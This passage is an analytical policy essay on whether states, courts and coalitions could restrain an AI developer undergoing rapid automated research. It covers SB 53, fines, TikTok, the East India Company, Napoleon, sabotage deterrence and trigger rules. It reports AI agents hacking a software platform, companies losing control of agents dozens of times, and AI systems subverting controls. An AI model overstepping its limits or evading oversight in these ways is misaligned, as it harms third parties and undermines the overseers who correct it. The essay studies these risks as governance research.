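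The 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states sent OpenAI a letter citing a Reuters report that the company had not noticed the hacking for a week. Employees may notice sooner, and SB 53 protects those who work on critical safety risks if they report a danger. But legislators removed contractors from this protection, and automated research leaves fewer people who could report a danger.

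The Hugging Face case also shows that a state can learn a lot by investigating, though this investigation began with OpenAI's own disclosure of the incident on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times.

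Officials would need different information to detect an intelligence explosion. In their work on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect confidential data on how companies divide their compute among activities, how much they spend on compute relative to staff, and how often AI systems subvert controls. SB 53 does not specifically require any of these figures. Evaluators placed inside companies could supply some of them.

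### Whether officials can judge what they find

Officials also need staff who can understand the evidence. In November 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Outside auditors could have made up for a shortage of staff, but California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and New York's dropped a similar one. New York will at least charge large developers fees to fund its new regulatory office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

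An early dispute over SB 53 depended on a technical judgement of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

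SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish but lets them decide most of what those frameworks contain. OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, applied it to its own model and then explained what the rule meant. A court could reject that explanation, but the attorney general would first need experts to show what the model could do.

### Fines and the revenue of a leading developer

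SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The bill originally allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York also cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher.

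The table shows how long Anthropic would need to take in each amount at its October 2026 run rate of $81 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 6.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 6.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 19 minutes |
| EU AI Act, based on 2025 turnover | under $168 million | about 18 hours |
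| EU AI Act, based on a full year at $81 billion | $2.4 billion | 11 days |

The two EU figures differ so much because Anthropic has grown so quickly. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, so its 2025 revenue was under $5.6 billion. If a company's revenue is *G* times last year's, the maximum EU fine is 3%/*G* of its current revenue, so the faster a developer grows, the smaller the fine is relative to its revenue.

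The state laws set their limits per violation, so the total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the state's suit relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, and seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If it counted misleading statements separately, the total could be far higher. In an earlier case under the state's consumer laws, courts counted misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants as violations, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million at $1,250 per violation.

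Small fines may still influence a company about to sell shares to the public, because a finding that it lied about safety could frighten investors. A court can also do more than impose fines. California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a company disobeys such an order, the judge can impose fines that grow each day or jail the people responsible. A developer that could easily afford the fines in SB 53 would find such an order much harder to ignore.

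### AI on both sides of a legal dispute

A developer could also use its AI to fight the case. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in which law students completed six legal tasks with or without AI. OpenAI's o1-preview made students roughly 34% to 140% more productive on the tasks where the gains were statistically significant, though it also invented some material. Today's models are much stronger, and a developer could run thousands of copies on a single case.

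A developer could use its AI to search the law for gaps. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Even an AI trained to obey the law could exploit a gap, because doing so is legal. The essay is about AI that works for the government, but a company's AI could do the same, and the company might find new gaps faster than a legislature could close old ones. Broad standards offer some protection, because gaps are harder to find in a ban on "unfair" business practices than in a detailed list of duties.

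Court procedure also limits what extra legal labour can achieve. In a US federal appeal, the main brief normally can't exceed 13,000 words, however many lawyers or AI agents worked on it. In civil cases, each side can normally question a witness for only one seven-hour day. A developer could still file more motions and appeals, and each would take up a judge's time. This seems more likely to delay the outcome by months than to win a case the developer deserved to lose, but a delay of that length may be enough for a developer that is growing rapidly.

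The state can also use AI to enforce the law. LawAI describes a system that combines records from many agencies, identifies possible crimes and recommends cases for prosecution. It would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody knew about. AI might help even more in an investigation of an AI developer, because AI systems that do research leave detailed logs. Chan and colleagues think these logs could make the systems' work easier to audit than human work. Investigators could subpoena the logs and have AI read all of them.

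However, a government could use the same tools to examine its opponents' affairs closely and ignore its allies' crimes. LawAI notes that defendants rarely succeed in arguing that prosecutors singled them out unfairly. Judge Lin found that officials punished Anthropic for criticizing them, so the risk is not just theoretical. The state might also have to buy its best investigative tools from the developer it was investigating.

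### TikTok and the choice not to enforce

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the US operations of its video app TikTok by 19 January 2025. If it did not, American app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app. The Supreme Court heard TikTok's challenge on 10 January and unanimously upheld the law a week later.

TikTok went offline on 18 January but returned the next day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. He took office on 20 January and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause in April, in June and twice in September. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. ByteDance completed a deal in January 2026, about a year after the deadline. It transferred the US business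 to a joint venture led by American investors and kept a stake of just under 20% in the venture.

Congress and the Supreme Court had acted on time, but there was little anyone could do to make the president enforce the law. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. ByteDance's leverage was its app, which had about 170 million American users and which Trump credited with helping him win young voters. An AI developer could make a stronger case for leniency if hospitals and ministries relied on its models.

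The law still had some effect while the government declined to enforce it. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February, more than three weeks after Trump's first order, and restored it only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be penalized. They had good reason to be careful, because the law allowed fines of $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. A later administration might have tried to collect those fines, since the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties. ByteDance eventually gave up control, so the law achieved part of its purpose a year late.

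Enforcement of SB 53 also depends on one official, because only California's attorney general can sue under it. The federal government might block the law as well. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

But a developer would have to win over many other officials too. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. Fifteen states have demanded that it preserve its records on Hugging Face, and the FTC has opened an industry-wide inquiry, though Myrow warns that such inquiries can take years. California sued OpenAI even though it had an obvious financial reason not to. Investment in AI helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and about half of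 the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### What a state controls at home

A determined government can do more than impose fines. A data center cannot leave the country, and if officials ordered the utility to cut its power, it would run only until its backup generators ran out of fuel. Officials could also target the developer's suppliers, as Congress did when it aimed the TikTok law at app stores and hosting companies. Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for much of its compute, so an order to those two companies could shut down many of its models even if Anthropic refused to cooperate.

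An AI developer would also be vulnerable if the government froze its bank accounts. Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so without access to its accounts it would soon miss payments to the companies that supply its chips and data centers.

A company also depends on the state for its legal existence. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California told OpenAI that its plan to restructure was "subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. They let the plan go ahead that October after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety oversight. Threatening to block a restructuring that investors are waiting for can be very effective, and it is faster and less drastic than revoking a corporate charter.

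Executives can lose their money in civil cases and their liberty in criminal ones. In its complaint against OpenAI, Florida seeks to hold Altman personally liable, according to the Florida Attorney General. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024, and a judge barred him from leaving the country. Within a month, Telegram announced that it would give the authorities more information about users suspected of crimes.

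Measures such as cutting the power to a data center are stronger than fines but less precise. A power cut stops both the developer's research and the models its customers use. Officials might hesitate for that reason, particularly if the government were a customer. California's governor recently ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, which suggests that the state does not yet have a more selective method it trusts.

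People such as bank staff, utility engineers and police must also carry out the orders. A developer would have to stop or win over enough of them to make the orders fail. That is much harder than persuading one attorney general not to issue the orders.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company is a hard test of whether a state can subdue a firm, because it had its own army. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. After its victory at Plassey in 1757, it became the dominant power in Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. By 1803 it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army.

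Parliament gained control of the East India Company gradually, usually when the Company needed something. In 1772 the Company was nearly bankrupt and asked for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million but also passed the Regulating Act of 1773, its first serious attempt to supervise the Company's rule in India. An act of 1784 put the Company's political decisions under a government board. When the charter came up for renewal, Parliament ended most of the trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, it transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown in 1858. Parliament took 85 years to get from the Regulating Act to full control, and it did not dissolve the Company until 1874.

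The Company resisted with money and influence. Many members of Parliament owned its shares or had made fortunes in India, and from 1767 the Company paid the government £400,000 a year. In 1783 its supporters, with the king's help, defeated a bill that would have placed it under commissioners chosen by Parliament. Parliament later impeached Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor-general, but his trial lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal.

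The Company never used its army against Parliament. Its soldiers were months away by sea, while its directors, shareholders and charter were in Britain. An AI developer is exposed in the same way if its executives and bank accounts are within its own government's reach, but it could use its strongest assets, models capable of hacking or persuasion, at home as easily as abroad.

The 85 years are a poor guide to how long a state would take to control an AI developer, because Parliament spent much of that time profiting from the East India Company or not trying to abolish it. They do show that a state can eventually bring a company under control and still act far too late for the people the company harms. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 may have killed millions while the Company kept collecting taxes. Parliament passed the Regulating Act three years later, when the Company ran short of money.

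## What the division of the world into separate states changes

The division of the world into states makes an AI developer harder to regulate, but it also makes world domination harder to achieve. Parliament could bring the East India Company under control because the Company's directors and charter were in Britain. People in Bengal, where the Company did much of its harm, had no such power over it. Most governments today would be about as badly placed to restrain an American AI developer, whose executives, bank accounts and data centers are mostly outside their jurisdiction. But a developer that wanted to dominate the world would have to overcome all of those governments, and it depends on several of them for its chips.

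### How far one state's law reaches

A state can normally send police only within its own territory, so its power over a foreign company comes mostly from the company's wish to do business there. The EU AI Act, for example, covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. French President Emmanuel Macron called for wider use of this leverage in November 2026, arguing that companies should have to accept a set of international safety principles before entering a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

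Denying a developer access to a market works only if the developer needs that market. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research has no sales of that model to lose, although it may still need the revenue from its older models. A ban also hurts the country that imposes it, because its businesses lose a tool that foreign competitors can still use. A small country that banned the leading model might hurt itself more than it hurt the developer.

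The United States has a much longer reach. Its June order took Fable 5 away from users in every country. An analysis in National Law Review describes an unenforced rule that could reach even further. In January 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, including models trained abroad in data centers built around American AI chips. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it never removed the text from its regulations, so it could start enforcing the rule without notice.

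Developers can threaten to leave when they dislike a law. Abiri cites a 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules became too strict. He also quotes Anthropic's 2025 warning that energy shortages might force American developers to move overseas, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. These threats are more credible against Europe than against the United States. A company can stop selling in France fairly quickly, but to leave the United States it would have to find or build new data centers and persuade its staff to move, and it would probably still need American chips. A developer might manage this over several years, but it would be much harder once officials had noticed a problem and begun to act.

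### Why governments hesitate to act alone

Even a government with the power to regulate AI developers may not use it, for fear of helping a foreign rival. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" when governments give up safety rules in the hope of winning the AI race and plan to deal with the risks afterwards. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order in 2025, saying that its requirements threatened American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI and Google used the same rivalry to argue against separate laws in each US state.

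Abiri finds a narrower version of this in China. A draft of its 2023 rules for generative AI would have required developers to obtain a licence before offering a service. The final version dropped this general requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls, because the government wanted faster development without giving up political control.

A simple model shows why two governments might both want restraint and still fail to practise it. Suppose the leading developer in each country creates a risk that costs both countries an expected *h*. A government can remove the risk from its own developer at a cost of *b* in slower progress, plus *a* because its country loses ground to the other. It gains from acting alone only if

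*h* > *a* + *b*

If both governments act, neither loses ground, and each country avoids the risk from both developers. Each gains from this agreement if

2*h* > *b*

With *h* at 3, *a* at 4 and *b* at 2, neither government would act alone, because 3 is less than 6. Each would gain 4 from an agreement. But each could gain another 3 by secretly breaking it, so they would also need a way to check on each other.

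Abiri objects that leads in AI don't last, which in these terms means that supporters of a race overestimate *a*. He also argues that good regulation can help innovation, which would make *b* small or even negative. His first point is weaker if automating AI research speeds up progress tenfold, because a few months' lead would then be worth far more. In that case, governments might be least willing to restrain their developers when they had the most reason to worry about them.

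Politicians' speeches do not prove that fear of China caused these decisions. Companies that dislike regulation have a reason to mention China, and some politicians would oppose the rules anyway. The fear also does not always prevent restrictions. In 2026, the US government took two of the country's best models offline for 19 days while Chinese developers kept releasing theirs.

### The Paris Call and the UN's proposal

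International agreements could reduce this fear, but those on AI have required little of their signers. Abiri notes that the only firm commitment in the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain was to meet again. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration at a February 2025 summit in Paris, although China signed it.

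The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is more specific. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes its main commitments:

- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for testing advanced models, covering misuse in hacking and weapons as well as loss of control. They will publish the results that are not sensitive in a shared repository.
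- Signers will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts test them, and set up ways to shut them down.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting risks.

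The first signers were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil-society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

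BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the list of participants included no EU officials, although the EU already has binding rules for developers.

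The Paris Call is also voluntary. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. He may be underestimating its effect on the two leading developers that signed, because journalists and investors can hold them to a public promise to allow independent tests. But the Call would not let Norway's government stop a training run in Texas.

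On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for something broader, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, to be developed "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He worried that power, which had once moved between countries, was now moving from states to a small number of companies and people. This is the imbalance at the centre of the five-premise argument. He said the institutions created after the Second World War were not equipped for this shift. He also warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

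The UN already has a scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI and a regular dialogue in which governments discuss it. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*, the dialogue's first two meetings were due in July 2026 and in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue was set up to give developers orders. Guterres's deadline is ambitious for an agreement among nearly 200 countries, but if AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, developers would make ten years of progress before the deadline passed.

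### Chips, off switches and rival models

Other states also limit what a developer can do, even when they have no law that applies to it. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Much of their memory comes from South Korea. A developer that tried to dominate the world would need companies in all these places to cooperate, or would have to replace them.

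Cutting off the supply of chips works slowly, however, because the developer keeps the chips it already has. Suppose its stock would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.6 each year, as the world's raw computing power recently did. After six months without deliveries, it would have 62% of the computing power it had planned for, and after a year 38%. This would seriously handicap a developer that needed to build robots or run many more copies of its models, but it would do much less to stop a few months of rapid software progress on existing hardware.

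The United States controls the most important parts of this supply chain, and it mainly uses that power against China. Chinese developers could previously use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

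The rule shows that a state can restrict computing power far outside its borders, but it restrains the developers that are behind. If Chinese developers released models half as often, the leading American developer would face less foreign competition, and premise 2 would be more likely to hold.

The Fable 5 shutdown gave America's allies a different reason to worry. At the G7 summit a few days later, Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies and the economies that relied on them. He also thought nobody would buy American AI under those conditions, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that he welcomed the admission that these models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist"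 and promised more money for French AI. G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the restricted models.

Macron was talking about a government cutting off access, but a developer could do the same. A company that could cut off a country's hospitals and ministries would have a strong bargaining position against that country's regulators. That position would weaken with each government that found a substitute.

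Few governments can build a substitute on their own. *National Law Review* reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for leading AI models. Many national AI projects rely on the models they are supposed to replace. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and South Korea reportedly removed the company Naver from its national programme for using components that others had trained. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed that mid-sized economies develop advanced AI together. Otherwise, countries without their own models or hardware would have to choose "between dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

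Downloading a model is much easier. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, although its users are not typical of all AI users. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so no foreign government or developer can switch off a copy that a country's companies have on their own computers. Open-weight models have recently lagged the best public models by several months, so they protect a country better against losing a service than against an attack by a much more capable model.

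### Escape velocity and the coalitions against Napoleon

Whether all these states could stop a developer depends partly on how fast they could act together. The model in *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* has four variables. Two describe the actor that might become dominant: how much power it has and how quickly it is gaining more. The others describe everyone else: how readily they form a coalition, and how much power they would have together. The actor reaches escape velocity if

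time to self-sustaining power < time to recognize the threat + time to coordinate + time to respond

This resembles the inequality for legal response time, but one regulator with a valid order may be enough to stop a company, whereas a coalition has to persuade members with different interests to take risks for one another. The coalition must also be strong enough to win, even if it acts in time.

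The author thinks a company could go from about $10 billion of annual revenue in 2025 to tens of trillions in less than four years. For Anthropic to reach even $10 trillion by the end of 2029, its October 2026 run rate would have to multiply by about 4.6 each year. At its average pace since May, revenue would multiply by three or four each year. The author's forecast therefore requires growth to speed up again and then continue at a size no company has approached. The author sees early signs of a coalition in Meta's price cuts and in the large AI companies that have jointly supported open weights.

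The author says Napoleon lost because he slowed down and gave his enemies time to unite, but this fits only part of the historical record. Britain fought in all five coalitions below.

| Coalition | Main continental powers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 1805 | Austria, Russia | Austria made peace after about three months of fighting |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia | Both made peace |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria | Austria made peace |
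| Sixth, 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Austria | Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Russia, Prussia, Austria | Napoleon lost at Waterloo and abdicated again |

The campaign of 1805 is good evidence for the model, because a coalition had formed against Napoleon but its members could not combine their forces in time. He marched his army from the Channel coast to southern Germany and captured an Austrian army at Ulm in October, before the Russians could join it.

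Austria, Prussia and Russia had all fought Napoleon and recognized the threat he posed, but he beat them separately and then offered terms that made peace more attractive than another war. Austria's emperor married his daughter to Napoleon in 1810, and Austria and Prussia sent troops to help him invade Russia in 1812. An AI developer could divide its opponents in a similar way by offering some countries early access to its best model.

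The decisive change came when Napoleon lost most of an army of about 600,000 in Russia. The loss left him much weaker and made joining the winning side less dangerous, so his enemies gained more than time to organize. Even then, Austria waited about six months after Prussia and Russia allied before entering the war. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a delay of that length would give the leader five years of progress at today's pace.

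The coalition was much faster in 1815. Napoleon landed in France on 1 March after escaping from exile on Elba. The great powers declared him an outlaw 12 days later and defeated him at Waterloo in June. Their representatives were already meeting in Vienna, and they had large armies ready from the previous war. Today's governments have no comparable alliance against a runaway AI developer, and none has fought such a developer before.

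Britain could keep financing new coalitions against Napoleon because he never managed to invade it. A state beyond the reach of a dominant AI developer might do the same against that developer. But a sea would not protect the state from a model that was good at hacking, and the state would need enough AI and industry of its own to keep fighting.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal relies on rivals being able to stop a leader without forming a coalition. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states already face what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would face disaster whether it succeeded or lost control of its AI. The rivals would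 therefore sabotage the project, and expecting sabotage should discourage any state from starting one.

Rivals could begin by spying on the project and secretly interfering with its training runs. If that failed, they could attack the power supply or cooling of its data centers, and finally bomb the data centers themselves. To keep this from turning into a wider war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and use inspections to reassure one another. They hope the threat of attack can keep the peace, while Katzke and Futerman see the same possible attacks as a danger of racing.

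The proposal depends on rivals noticing a bid for dominance, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called the difficulty of doing so an observability problem. Spies can count data centers, but rapid software progress may leave few visible signs. Even after its investigation, METR was very uncertain how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less than METR did.

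A rival state would also have to decide when to attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable event, such as a missile strike. AI progress has no obvious equivalent. If a rival thinks a project has a 10% chance of leading to domination, it gains from a successful attack only if domination would be more than ten times as bad as the retaliation it expects. Two governments could easily disagree about those numbers, and the leading state might not believe a threat that would do the rival so much harm to carry out.

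Sabotage may only delay a developer. The developer can keep copies of its model weights in several places and spread its work across many data centers, some of which also serve banks and hospitals. Anthropic already uses several cloud companies' data centers. A rival that destroyed one site might start a war and slow the developer by only a few weeks.

These are serious problems for a system meant to keep the peace for decades, but sabotage still matters. A developer that wanted to dominate other countries would have to expect them to try to steal from it or disrupt its work, and its own government would have to consider what an attack on its territory might lead to. The threat of sabotage seems more useful as a reason for that government to accept inspections than as a substitute for them.

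### The home state's interest

The developer's home state would be best placed to intervene earlier. It can question the staff, stop deliveries of chips and cut the power without attacking another country. The United States can also limit whom the leading American developers sell to abroad. No coalition could do all of this as quickly.

But the home state may also gain the most from the developer's success. It would collect taxes on the company's profits, and its army and intelligence agencies could be the first to use the new models. If a rapid advance seemed likely to put the United States permanently ahead of China, an American president could see slowing the developer as giving up that lead. In the model of two governments, *a* would be very large.

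The US government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 fit this mixture of motives. The government was willing to confront a leading developer, but it used its power to seek better access for itself and restrict others' access, not to limit what the company could train. In September, Trump brought together AI executives who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

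Countries that rely on the US government to protect them from American AI developers cannot be sure that it will. If a developer became powerful enough to threaten them, the government might help it, or take control of it and use the same power. The people most exposed to the developer would have no vote in the United States, the country that could stop it.

The home state would also be risking its own authority. The escape-velocity model's author agrees, in the comments under his post, that a faster transition makes it more likely that a company will end up dominant instead of its government. A government that lets its developer race ahead must be confident that it can still control the company later. Acting early would be easier, but officials would have to give up visible benefits to avoid a danger they could not yet prove.

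## Whether rules made in advance could remove the delay

A government can decide how to respond to a danger before there is proof of it. Premise 4 adds together the time officials need to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision, but a legislature can do most of the deciding years earlier. The order that took Fable 5 offline was quick partly because Congress had already given the Commerce Department its export powers. Someone can therefore accept all the argument's claims about the speed of AI and still deny that the law must be late.

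### How a trigger works

A pre-authorised trigger is a rule that takes effect only when a measurement reaches a set level. It has four parts: a regularly measured indicator, a threshold, a duty that applies automatically once the indicator crosses the threshold, and a court that can review the result.

US banking law has had such a rule since the early 1990s. If a bank's tangible equity (roughly, what its owners would have left after it paid its debts) falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have to take control of it within 90 days. Congress wrote the rule after regulators let failing savings banks stay open in the 1980s, at great cost to taxpayers. The rule saves time and makes it harder for officials to go easy on a bank with powerful friends.

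For an AI developer, a trigger would reduce *D* almost to zero. *N* would depend mainly on how often the developer reported. If it reports every *T* months and takes *F* months to prepare each report, officials learn that it has crossed the threshold at most *T* + *F* months later. With quarterly reports that take a month to prepare, the delay is at most four months. If AI is advancing ten times as fast as it is today, that equals 40 months of progress at today's pace. Automatic weekly readings would cut the delay to about a week, or about ten weeks of progress at today's pace.

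A trigger can still be late if the indicator lags. A bank's equity falls only after its loans have gone bad, and many of the banks that failed after 2008 caused large losses to the deposit insurance fund despite the rule.

### A limit on automated research

Suppose a law applies once AI completes more than half of a developer's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's own figure rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If it kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass 50% in January 2027. The developer would then have to freeze the compute it gives to automated research and let government evaluators examine its newest model. It could go to court immediately, but the freeze would stay in place until a judge ruled. If Congress would otherwise have needed a year to agree on the same limit, the law would avoid a delay equal to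 ten years of progress at today's pace.

But the measure could easily be wrong. Suppose the developer's research consists of 1,000 tasks a month, of which AI does 400 alone. The AI then runs 500 extra tests that nobody would have bothered to run before. Its share rises to 900 out of 1,500, or 60%, although research is hardly any faster. The measure could also miss a real speedup, which is more dangerous. The AI's share could stay at 45% while it took over the tasks that had been holding up all the others.

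Developers could also game the threshold without lying. If AI does 600 of the 1,000 tasks alone, the company can ask employees to click "approve" at each step of 150 of them. Those 150 tasks would then count as having closer human supervision, and the share that AI does alone would fall from 60% to 45%.

False alarms would be common even if every developer reported honestly. Suppose five developers each report four times a year, and one of the 20 reports coincides with a real acceleration. If an indicator catches 90% of real accelerations and wrongly goes off in 5% of the other reports, it would produce an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones a year, so more than half of the alarms would be false. Requiring a second, equally accurate indicator to go off as well would cut the false alarms to about 0.05 a year if the two made independent errors, but it would raise the chance of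 missing a real acceleration from 10% to 19%. The errors probably would not be independent, because both figures would come from the same company's records.

Making the first duty light would help. A false alarm that brings in inspectors for two weeks does little harm, but one that stops research for three months could cause a company to lose its place in the market.

### A waiting period for new models

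On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a rule that does not require anyone to measure automation. He asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successors, so that researchers would have time to test it and improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He would let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new models if they advance the frontier, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

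The proposal works by lengthening *P*, the time the developer needs to become powerful. With a 60-day wait, a developer can complete at most six rounds of improvement a year, and with a 90-day wait, four. When software progress is ten times as fast as today, software improves twofold about every two weeks. If only the newest model could drive that progress, then with a 60-day wait each round would have to improve software roughly 20-fold to maintain that pace, and with a 90-day wait, 95-fold. Under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule, a twofold improvement would be enough, so the rule would barely slow an intelligence explosion.

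The waiting period has gaps. Developers could keep using older models for research while the new one was on hold. A developer might also improve one model many times through post-training and argue that none of the versions was new. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would also need a threshold, and it is much harder to measure whether a model is too powerful to control than whether 60 days have passed.

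### Finding out sooner

Every trigger depends on information that developers now mostly keep to themselves. Two proposals for collecting it would shorten *N*. Chan and colleagues recommend that developers report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers, which would allow a better estimate of *r*. The reports would also cover how companies supervise AI in important research decisions and how they decide to use a model more widely inside the company. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have CAISI track how well AI can develop new AI models on its own.

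Chan and colleagues also propose limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, which would lengthen *P*. They also propose ways to pause particular research workloads in data centers, which would shorten *E*. A selective pause would be much easier for officials to order than a power cut, because hospitals could keep using the developer's released models while its research stopped.

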